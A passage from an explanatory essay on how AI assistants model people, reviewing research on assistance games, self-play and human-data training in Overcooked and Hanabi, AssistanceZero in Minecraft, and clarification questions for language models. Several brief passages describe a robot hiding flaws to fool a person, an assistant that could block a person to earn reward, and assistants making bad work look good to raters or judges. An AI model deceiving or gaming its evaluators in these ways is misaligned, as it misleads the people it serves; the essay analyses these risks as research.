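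According to a commenter in the 2016 discussion who posted as orthonormal, Hadfield-Menell already knew that a simple version of the approach goes wrong with irrational people. He was planning to have the robot consider hypotheses about a person's reward and her psychology together. This would work in the house example. Suppose the robot gives a probability f to the possibility that hidden flaws would fool her. If she approves a house with hidden flaws, she may like manipulation, or she may object to it and have been fooled. Hiding the flaws in the next house is then worth

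(11 − 100f) / (1 + f)

This is more than 8 only if f is below about 2.8%. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of fooling her, it values the next such house at only 0.9, so it goes back to building openly.

But the robot can't learn f by watching her approve more houses, because she would approve them whether she liked manipulation or was fooled every time. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same problem arises for behaviour in general, so the designer has to supply some of the robot's doubt about her judgment in advance.

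## Does training without a human model avoid these errors?

A designer who trains a robot by trial and error doesn't have to choose a β, list the possible rewards or decide how far to trust someone's judgment. But the robot learns to respond to whatever its training partners do, so those partners serve as an implicit human model. If real people behave differently, the robot will misread them, much as it would with a bad explicit model.

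### Left or right

Suppose a robot and a person walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they bump into each other. The robot already knows what the person wants, so reward inference wouldn't help. It only needs to predict which way she will go.

In self-play, the robot practises with a copy of itself. If the copy keeps left with probability p, keeping left is worth p to the robot and keeping right is worth 1 − p. Neither side is better at first, but random variation soon makes one slightly more common. If p rises to 0.55, for example, keeping left is worth more, so training makes both players keep left more often until p reaches 1. The robot then scores 1 in every practice game but 0 with a person who keeps right.

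This robot contains no estimate of how often people keep left, but it acts as a planner would if its estimate were above 50%. An estimate of 51% leads to the same action as one of 100%, so an engineer can't infer a specific number by watching the robot.

Now suppose the robot trains with a pool of different partners, and sees each one lean to one side before it has to choose. The lean matches the partner's choice 80% of the time. If 90% of the partners keep left, then after a lean to the right

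P(right | leans right) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Keeping left is still the better choice, so the robot learns to ignore the lean. If the pool were even, the probability would be 0.8, and the robot would learn to follow the lean.

| Training partners | What the robot learns | Score where everyone keeps right | Score where 90% keep left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that settled on left | Always keep left | 0 | 0.9 |
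| 90% keep left | Always keep left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half keep left, half keep right | Follow the lean | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If training finds the best policy, a robot that maximizes its average score over a pool of partners acts as if its prior matched the pool. A more varied pool helps the robot in an unfamiliar town, but slightly lowers its score in a town that a lopsided pool would have matched.

### Soup with strangers

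In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. Both cooks know this reward, so the robot again has to work out only its partner's behaviour. Each of the five kitchens poses a different coordination problem. In a ring-shaped one, for example, the cooks block each other unless they walk round in the same direction.

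Two kinds of robot learned without any human data. One trained through self-play. The other trained in a population of three robots that practised with each other, and the training procedure regularly replaced the worst robot with an altered copy of the best.

For a third kind, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players' moves. This network is a black-box human model. They then trained a robot by trial and error with the network as its partner. They trained a second network on the other half of the recordings to simulate the human in tests.

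The self-play and population-trained robots scored very well with partners trained the same way and far worse with the simulated human. They struggled to match even a robot trained only to copy people's moves. The robot trained with a model that imitated people did much better, though not as well as one trained with the simulated human itself.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one kind of robot. The robot trained on human data outscored both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01) was significant. Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games, in many of which people seemed to be testing the robot's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p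 = 0.06).

The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play robots kept taking the same route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to stay clear of it. The simulated human could not learn this. Neither could the imitated human that the other robot had trained with, so that robot never learned to take advantage of people's ability to adapt.

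A self-play robot learns to coordinate with a copy of itself, so its own policy is its implicit human model. Carroll and colleagues tested this model by scoring how well each robot's policy predicted the moves that people made. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted them poorly, while the imitation network did much better. The researchers conclude that the self-trained robots were "effectively using a bad model of the human".

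Having a human model did not guarantee success either. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that searched for the best plan given a model of its partner. It did well when that model was the test network, but when the model was the other imitation network, the planner often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. A model good enough for training was therefore not good enough for planning, although the researchers had made loops more likely by making the planner and the networks deterministic to save computation.

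### Why competition is more forgiving

Self-play has produced robots that beat experts at Go without playing with humans in training. But Go is competitive, so an opponent's mistakes help the robot. In a competitive example from Carroll and colleagues, the robot picks the move that earns it 3 against the best reply, and it gets 7 if the human replies badly. In their cooperative example, the robot picks the move that earns the pair 8 if the human replies well. A bad reply leaves them with 1, the worst result in the game.

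An optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, but a good strategy in a cooperative game does not, because its value depends on the partner playing her part.

Competition also produces more varied practice than cooperation does. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain that each player in a competitive game gains by finding the other's weaknesses, so self-play keeps generating new situations. Once two cooperating players agree on a side of the corridor, neither gains by trying the other side.

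How much worse a robot does with people it hasn't trained with also depends on the game. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that an assistant like Woodward and colleagues' should work reasonably well with real people, because there are only a few sensible strategies for a person in the fruit game. He did not expect this to hold in games with many ways to interact.

### Shuffling the labels

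Human recordings are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to make self-play less dependent on arbitrary conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, kept the copy as a partner but randomly swapped the labels of things that are interchangeable in the game. In the corridor, exchanging left and right changes nothing important. Under Other-Play, the copy's "left" therefore means right half the time, and a robot that always keeps left scores only 0.5. The robot maximizes

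average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, φ is a randomly chosen relabelling, and J is the reward the pair can expect.

In the Other-Play paper's simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. A robot trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but two robots trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. A robot trained with Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can identify without a prior agreement.

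Hu and colleagues then tried Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25, and the colours are interchangeable. Self-play robots averaged 24.0 with their training partners but only 2.5 with robots from other training runs. One robot hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Other-Play raised the average between robots from different training runs from 2.5 to 15.3. When the robots also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, Other-Play raised that average from 17.7 to 22.1.

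Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play robot and one with a leading self-play robot. They averaged 15.75 with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. In 20 comparisons of games with the same deck, Other-Play scored higher in 15 and lower in three (p = 0.004).

That self-play robot had averaged 21.0 with similar robots from other training runs, so doing well with unfamiliar robots didn't mean that it would do well with people. Other-Play also assumes that the partner avoids arbitrary choices too. In a town where everyone keeps right, Other-Play would ignore that useful fact because it treats the two sides as interchangeable. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded shared cues like this from the problem.

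The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are computationally hard to find. They got competitive results without such a list by training a series of players, each learning to respond to the one below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learned a wider class of symmetries instead of requiring the designer to supply them.

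### A pool of beginners and experts

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a more direct method, which they call Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

- Train 32 self-play robots separately, so that they settle on different conventions. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
- Train a new robot with all 96 saved versions as partners. These partners no longer learn, so the new robot has to adapt to them.

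The early versions stand in for beginners. The robot and a simulated human delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the pool included these versions, but 4.7 when it contained only fully trained ones. Increasing the pool from four self-play robots to 32 raised the average from 8.4 soups to 10.6, but using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play robot earned higher scores than robots trained by self-play, in a population of 32, or with an imitated human (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to the other robots, though the preference over the one trained with an imitated human was barely significant (p = 0.047). It behaved more like people in some ways, such as using both cooking pots about equally, while the other robots strongly favoured one.

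This result reversed the 2019 ranking, in which training with human data did better than training without it. But Strouse and colleagues recorded about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues. The study is good evidence that training with a varied pool of partners can beat training with a single imitation of human play based on little data, but weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary.

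All the partners in the pool also had the same goal. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so all the self-play partners make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and the Fictitious Co-Play robot spoils it. The robot that considers only lemons and plums when its user wants a pear makes a similar mistake. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and can't infer preferences in general.

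### New kitchens as well as new partners

The robots in all these Overcooked studies trained in the same kitchens where they later worked with people. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might do better if one robot had to handle arbitrary kitchens, because it would have to learn more general ways to coordinate. Jha and colleagues tested this idea by training a robot only with itself, but in a different kitchen each time. The kitchens came from a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different ones.

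Robots trained by Fictitious Co-Play in a single kitchen scored 0 with unfamiliar partners in 100 new kitchens. So did robots trained by E3T, which adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains a network to predict them. Jha and colleagues suggest that these robots had learned particular sequences of movements instead of the structure of the task.

They then recruited 80 people to play in two of the original kitchens. The robot trained across kitchens hadn't trained in either of these two, but it outscored a Fictitious Co-Play robot that had. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in them. Participants still found it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least often. People may like a robot that stays out of their way even if it doesn't help them make more soup.

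Training in varied kitchens didn't eliminate conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. Robots trained by Jha and colleagues' method handled new goal positions well, but their scores dropped with new partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and kitchens. They trained a handful of self-play partners across many kitchens, saved each at three stages of training, then trained a new robot with this pool, again across many kitchens.

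In the same two Overcooked kitchens, 73 people scored higher with this robot than with any of five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Zhang and colleagues call the results state of the art under their evaluation, but they didn't test E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study, so it isn't clear which method is best.

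In a study with 40 participants, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that teams of a person and a robot generally scored lower than teams of two robots, and attributed this to differences in people's experience with the game. All these Overcooked experiments use a known reward and short games. They show that a robot can learn to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner, but provide little evidence about whether it could learn what that partner wants.

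### Reading an assumption or testing for it

An engineer can read and correct a wrong number in an explicit human model, such as the assumed error rate in the juicing example. A model-free robot has no such number, so the engineer has to notice that the robot fails with certain people and then work out what those people have in common.

Tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose one person in 50 has a habit that confuses the robot. A random sample of 20 people, the size of the Hanabi study, has a 67% chance of including nobody with that habit. With 114 people, the chance is still 10%.

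The engineer does have the training partners, though, and can compare their moves with recordings of people, as Carroll and colleagues did. The comparison can reveal a poor set of partners before the robot works with people. It won't show how the robot learned to respond to each partner, or what it will do with someone who resembles none of them.

Researchers can also look for the assumption inside the network. Zhang and colleagues trained their robot to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner's moves. A simple classifier could then use the robot's memory to classify partners, better than chance, as coming from an early, middle or late stage of training. Its accuracy improved as the game went on. With real people, the same classifier's estimates loosely matched the experience they reported.

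This is a useful check, but it can describe a person only in the categories the researchers chose. Someone who plays expertly but dislikes onions would be classified as a beginner, an expert or something in between. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory captures a partner's broad skill level, not their specific intentions.

To correct a wrong implicit assumption, the engineer usually has to add partners to the pool and retrain the robot. Training took three to eight days in Strouse and colleagues' experiments, depending on pool size.

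With a varied pool, the robot doesn't have to rely on a single description of everybody. If a designer assumes that people plan perfectly, the robot will be wrong about anyone who doesn't, which may be every user. A pool with beginners and experts is more likely to contain someone similar to the next user.

But a pool of training partners can also misrepresent everybody. The 32 fully trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play had different conventions, but none was clumsy. Strouse and colleagues found that people stand still for much of the game, which fully trained partners rarely do. That probably explains much of the drop from 10.6 soups to 4.7 when the pool left out early versions of the partners. Similarly, the corridor robot that trained with an even pool learned to wait for the person to lean, so neither moves if the person waits for the robot to go first.

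A reward-inferring robot can also use variety by considering several human models at once, as in the proposed remedy for the house-building robot, though the true model may still be missing from its list.

Designers of training pools face the same difficulty when people want different things. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method that gives each partner a random extra reward during self-play, so that some might learn to prefer tomatoes, for example. The designer still has to choose the possible extra rewards, just as the designer of an assistance game has to choose the possible values of θ. Recordings of real people can include habits and tastes that the designer didn't think of, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining a varied pool with partners that imitate people.

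## Which approach has worked better when the two were compared?

Two studies compare the designs more directly than the Overcooked experiments do. One tested several kinds of robot car on the same simulated road, and the other trained assistants to help people build houses in Minecraft.

### Overtaking a simulated driver

In the driving study by Choudhury and colleagues, the robot car starts behind a human driver in the same lane. Its reward resembles hers but gives ten times as much weight to forward progress. The best plan is to move slightly off the centre of the lane so that she makes room, which works only if the robot can predict her reaction. The study tests which kind of human model is more useful, although it is not an assistance game because the robot pursues its own reward.

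The robots learned from different data:

- The theory-of-mind robot had recordings of the driver reacting to another car, and inferred the weights in her reward from them.
- One black-box robot trained a network on the same recordings. Another alternated between training its network and driving near her, so it also saw how she reacted to its own manoeuvres.
- The model-free robot learned a policy by proximal policy optimization (PPO), using only its own driving.

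In the first experiment, the simulated driver planned exactly as the theory-of-mind robot assumed, so that robot scored highest and needed the least data. The black-box robot trained only on recordings never learned to overtake, probably because its planner tried manoeuvres unlike any in the recordings, which its network predicted badly. The black-box robot that practised with the driver scored almost as high as the theory-of-mind robot, but needed about a hundred times as much data.

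Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways that the theory-of-mind robot didn't account for, and compared that robot with the black-box robot that practised.

| Change to the driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots, dislikes cars in her blind spots, or swerves early to avoid a car (three separate tests) | Theory of mind stays ahead |
| Can steer and accelerate only half as hard | Both score lower, theory of mind stays ahead |
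| Cares about distance more in some directions than in others | Black box moves ahead after 900 samples |
| Plans only one step ahead | Black box moves ahead after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead when a car comes up behind | Black box is far ahead |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks because the robot approached from directly behind, so it was rarely in a blind spot and never triggered the early swerve. With the driver who planned one step ahead, the theory-of-mind robot stopped improving after about 250 samples. That robot always changed lanes completely, while the black-box robot eventually learned that it could make the driver move over.

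The last experiment took robots trained on the original driver and tested them with each of the seven changed drivers, without further training. The theory-of-mind robot did better than the black-box robot with all seven, even those with whom a retrained black-box robot would have beaten it easily. So the better design depends on how much the robot can learn about the particular person it will meet. A robot new to someone's home has little data about her, so a roughly correct assumption helps a lot. After months of watching her, the robot may do better without that assumption.

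The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still never matched them. Rohin Shah called this result unfair in the Alignment Newsletter because only the other robots had the physics built in. Even before seeing any data, those robots could plan a sensible path along the road, although they would hit the driver's car.

Choudhury and colleagues tried to make up for this by letting the model-free robot practise on an empty road first, without counting that practice as data, but it didn't help much. Even a robot that has learned to drive can't use the physics to compare possible plans at every step, as the planners did. The experiment also used only one algorithm and one training run, so it is weak evidence about how well a model-free robot can learn to understand people.

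### A house with 10^400 possible plans

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the designs in an assistance game where a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The assistant can see the grid and the person's actions, but only the person can see the plan of the house. They share a reward of +1 for each block placed or broken that brings the grid closer to the plan, and −1 for each that takes it further away.

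Here θ is the entire plan, with more than 10^400 possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. No computer could store a probability for each one. But the plans came from houses that people had built, and houses have regularities that a network can learn. All the tests used houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

The model-free assistant again used PPO. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, so the physics wasn't the obstacle this time. Without seeing the plan, it built nothing useful. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy to learn from, because it depended partly on the human's moves and even a sensible guess about a block was often wrong. Early in training, almost everything the assistant built lost points, so it learned to build very little.

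The researchers tried several remedies. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the task is then no longer an assistance game. They warn that this reward could also give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. An extra training signal for choosing the right type of block also helped a little. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses, with a simulated human who had limited time to build.

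| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with a memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### How the search uses a guess about the plan

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result of each move. An assistant doesn't know this, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a plan it can't see. So AssistanceZero has a recurrent network that makes four predictions from the history of the game, h:

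- which of the assistant's own actions look promising
- how much reward the pair will earn from now on
- what the human will do next
- which type of block the plan has at each location

The search repeatedly imagines how the game might continue. At each imagined step it picks the assistant's action a_R that maximizes

Q(h, a_R) + c × π(a_R | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a_R))

Q is the average result of action a_R in the search so far, and π is the network's estimate of how promising that action is. N(h) is the number of actions the search has tried from this point, and N(h, a_R) is the number of those that were a_R, so the right-hand term is larger for promising actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between Q and that term.

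The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction, works out what the grid would look like, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans:

estimated reward = Σ_θ p(θ | h′) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where h′ is the history with the imagined actions added. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives a location a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being air. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the chance of stone were only 40%, it would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

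When the search reaches a new history, it uses the network's estimate of future reward to update the averages for the actions that led there. It does this 100 times for each move in training. The network then learns to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the human's moves and the plan, all of which are available during training.

Learning to predict the plan is not enough by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO assistants to predict it, and the best of these built only 2.8% of the house, less than the same assistant built without the extra task. The prediction seems to help when a planner uses it. However, AssistanceZero also trained for longer (about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO) and searched before each step. Testing an assistant that used the same search but predicted rewards without predicting the plan would show how much of AssistanceZero's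 advantage comes from inferring the reward.

### Who should the assistant practise with?

AssistanceZero also needs a simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them solo and half with an experienced player assisting. They then tested how well eight human models predicted people's moves and how fast the models built. The table shows four of the models, and a lower prediction error is better.

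| Human model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Network that imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. The imitation network predicted moves well but built too slowly, because its small errors added up. The combined model uses the imitation network to find moves a person might make, then searches among them for ones that make progress on the house.

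Assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing human models did worst when paired with other simulated humans, and those trained with combined models generally did best. Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked robots also did better when trained with a humanlike partner. So the most successful reward-inferring robot so far didn't use the standard assumption that humans are Boltzmann-rational. It still needed a human model, and the designers had to adjust how much that model searched until the model built at a human pace.

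### Sixteen people in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants that learned by imitation, to resemble the way companies train language models. They trained a network on 10,000 simulated building sessions, with the plan removed, to predict the builder's next move, like the autocomplete in a code editor. They then trained a version of it further on recordings of the experienced player assisting people. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to copy good answers.

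With the combined human model, the fine-tuned assistant built 2.9% of the house and saved the human about 4 actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 66. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve its performance.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with a human expert who couldn't see the plan. The order varied so that practice wouldn't favour one condition, and nobody knew which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

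Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this response, which follows from treating the person's action as evidence about the plan, much as the theory of assistance games would suggest.

This is good evidence that an assistant trained to solve an assistance game can help people it has never met. But the study didn't include the PPO assistant, so it doesn't test reward inference against model-free learning with real people.

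### How much of the belief survives in the network?

An engineer can inspect two parts of exact reward inference, the belief and the human model that updates it. AssistanceZero keeps a version of the belief. An engineer can read its prediction for any location, such as "70% stone", and check in finished houses whether about 70% of the locations with that prediction were stone.

The network predicts each location separately. Suppose a house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The network gives each wall block a 50% chance of being stone, as it would if the builder chose each block by tossing a coin. This doesn't change the expected reward of placing the next block, and the search can account for the link between blocks by running the network again after a simulated move. But an engineer can't tell from the predictions whether they describe a house of one material or a random mix.

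The human model is harder to recover from AssistanceZero than from the robot in the fruit game, whose table listed the probability of a step towards the lemons for each θ. AssistanceZero predicts the human's next move from the history alone and contains no separate estimate of how likely that move would be under a different plan. The rule that turns actions into evidence is spread through the network's memory, so if the assistant misreads a correction, there is no single probability to change.

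The assistant's belief about the house plan may not determine its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network pick actions directly. The assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house without search and 27.0% with it. Without search, it still predicts the plan, but it doesn't calculate its actions from that prediction. If an engineer changed the prediction for a block from "70% stone" to "100% air", the assistant would still place the stone. With the search on, the change would at least lower the estimated reward of placing it.

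The learned network therefore retains most of the performance but is harder to reason about. Keeping the search on would preserve a link between belief and action, but it would take some extra computing time.

### Training the belief to be useful

AssistanceZero trains its belief to match the truth. Some designs go further and also train it to improve the robot's performance. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, built a system of this kind called BRACE, in which a person and a controller jointly move a cursor or a robot arm. The movement is a blend of what the person does and what an expert controller would do:

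action = (1 − γ) × person's input + γ × expert's input

BRACE starts with an ordinary Bayesian belief about which target the person wants. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, so a movement is less likely the more its direction and size differ from the best movement towards a target. A network then computes γ from the state, the whole belief and the surroundings, such as nearby obstacles. Training uses the task reward to adjust both this network and the part that calculates the belief.

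After the belief's initial training, Farhadi and colleagues trained it together with the controller, because a belief that was accurate on average could still make the controller misjudge when to help, for example by backing off in a narrow passage. The system succeeded 94.9% of the time with this approach, compared with 81.5% when they froze the belief after its initial training and 90.7% when they trained both from scratch.

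In theory, an optimal planner needs only an exact belief, so distorting that belief can't help. The improvement means that the original belief was inaccurate, that the controller wasn't optimal, or both. Farhadi and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much the robot loses by not knowing the goal, but the theorem takes the belief as given, so only the experiment supports joint training.

The drawback is that the numbers may no longer be probabilities. Suppose a person's movements make it 60% likely that she wants a glass and 40% likely that she wants a small pill bottle, which is harder to grasp. Training might raise the pill bottle's number from 0.4 to 0.6 because the controller then starts helping in time. The team does better, but people who move like this still want the pill bottle only 40% of the time. A robot that inferred rewards exactly would account for the difficulty of grasping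 the bottle in its planning and keep its belief at 40%.

Twelve people tested BRACE on a cursor task. They reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, compared with 72.1% unaided and 89.8% with the model-free method that Reddy and colleagues had used for Lunar Lander. This favours explicit inference, but BRACE had a correct list of targets and an expert controller to copy, while Reddy and colleagues had designed their method to work without such a list. People liked BRACE partly because the screen showed which target it had inferred, which is a practical benefit of explicit inference even if the inferred probabilities are slightly off.

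### Ratings instead of a shared task

Companies have mostly trained language-model assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. People compare two replies to the same conversation, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that this model scores highly. Unlike in an assistance game, the person doesn't work on the task alongside the assistant, and each comparison usually covers only one turn of the conversation.

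This matters when a request is ambiguous. Suppose it has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Answering at once, based on the likelier meaning, is worth 0.6 on average. Asking the user which one she meant and then answering correctly is worth 0.9, if the penalty for bothering her is 0.1. But someone who rates only the next reply compares a question that hasn't yet achieved anything with an answer that is probably right. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such ratings discourage assistants from asking, and can also reward them for making bad work look good.

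They propose training language models in an assistance game instead. The actions are chat messages, and θ is a written description of what the user wants, which the assistant can't see. One language model plays the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. Another reads the description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests the program must pass. If the simulated user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to fix bugs she would never notice.

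A judge that knows the goal is harder to mislead than a user who sees only the result, but the judge is still a language model, and the assistant can learn to produce what it rates highly. The proposal also still relies on a human model, in this case the simulated user.

### Does it matter who plays the user?

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested a design very close to this proposal. The researchers took users' goals from real conversations, hid them from the assistant and showed them to the simulated user and the judges. They then trained copies of a small assistant (3 billion parameters), changing only the simulated user.

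One assistant was trained with a simulated user that was an ordinary language model instructed to act like a person. It earned higher rewards in training, but in a study with 283 people, participants preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. Another assistant was trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages. It won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% of comparisons with the first assistant.

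Using a larger model to simulate the user produced a better assistant when that model was trained on real messages, but not when it was role-playing. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-players being too cooperative and predictable. The benefit was largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and they found no clear difference in maths or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had also found that assistant models make poor simulated users, and that assistants perform worse with more realistic ones.

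Suh and colleagues trained a model-free assistant on an assistance game. In Minecraft, this approach failed almost completely. A language model probably has an easier start because it has already been trained on a great deal of text by people with goals. Suh and colleagues' experiment therefore supports Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of game more than their method of solving it.

A simulated user may also be able to replace the judge. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user itself supplies the reward as it reacts to each reply. Small assistants trained this way satisfied more items on an automated checklist than those trained with a separate judge, and needed much less computation. But the simulated user then serves as both the human model and the source of reward, so an error in it could affect both.

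### Teaching a language model when to ask

Other researchers have concentrated on clarifying questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when and what to ask, with another model judging the questions. This raised the trained model's success rate on a set of customer-service conversations from 26% to 46%. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant practises with a simulated user, and its instructions include the size of the penalty for asking a question, so one model can suit both patient and impatient users.

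*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how informative the reply is. It compares how likely a fixed model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

reward for asking = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

If the reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A question whose reply changes nothing earns nothing. The assistant learns to ask as if it valued information, but it doesn't need to keep an explicit belief to do so. (Ellis and colleagues' empowerment training avoids goals altogether.)

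One recent system, REVOIR, does keep a belief about what the user means. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversation as an assistance game, which REVOIR solves approximately while running, without any training. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how the user would reply to a question under each meaning, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty for asking.

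REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. In the example with two meanings, if the user will correct a wrong answer at a penalty of 0.1, answering at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, more than the 0.9 from asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR often switched from asking to answering when the penalty for a correction was small. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt well, and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

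On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. This is the most direct evidence so far that an explicit belief can help a language model, and it counts against Chan's view that the formalism is too hard to apply to large models. However, language models simulated the users, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

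REVOIR's belief is easier to read than AssistanceZero's, because its hypotheses are sentences and its decision follows from their weights. When REVOIR makes a mistake, an engineer can see whether it never considered what the user wanted or gave the right meaning too little weight. But a language model sets the weights by judging how well each hypothesis fits, and they may not behave like probabilities. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), language models followed ambiguous instructions about which piece to place. They asked more questions when the beliefs they reported were more uncertain, but this uncertainty poorly predicted when they would place the wrong piece.
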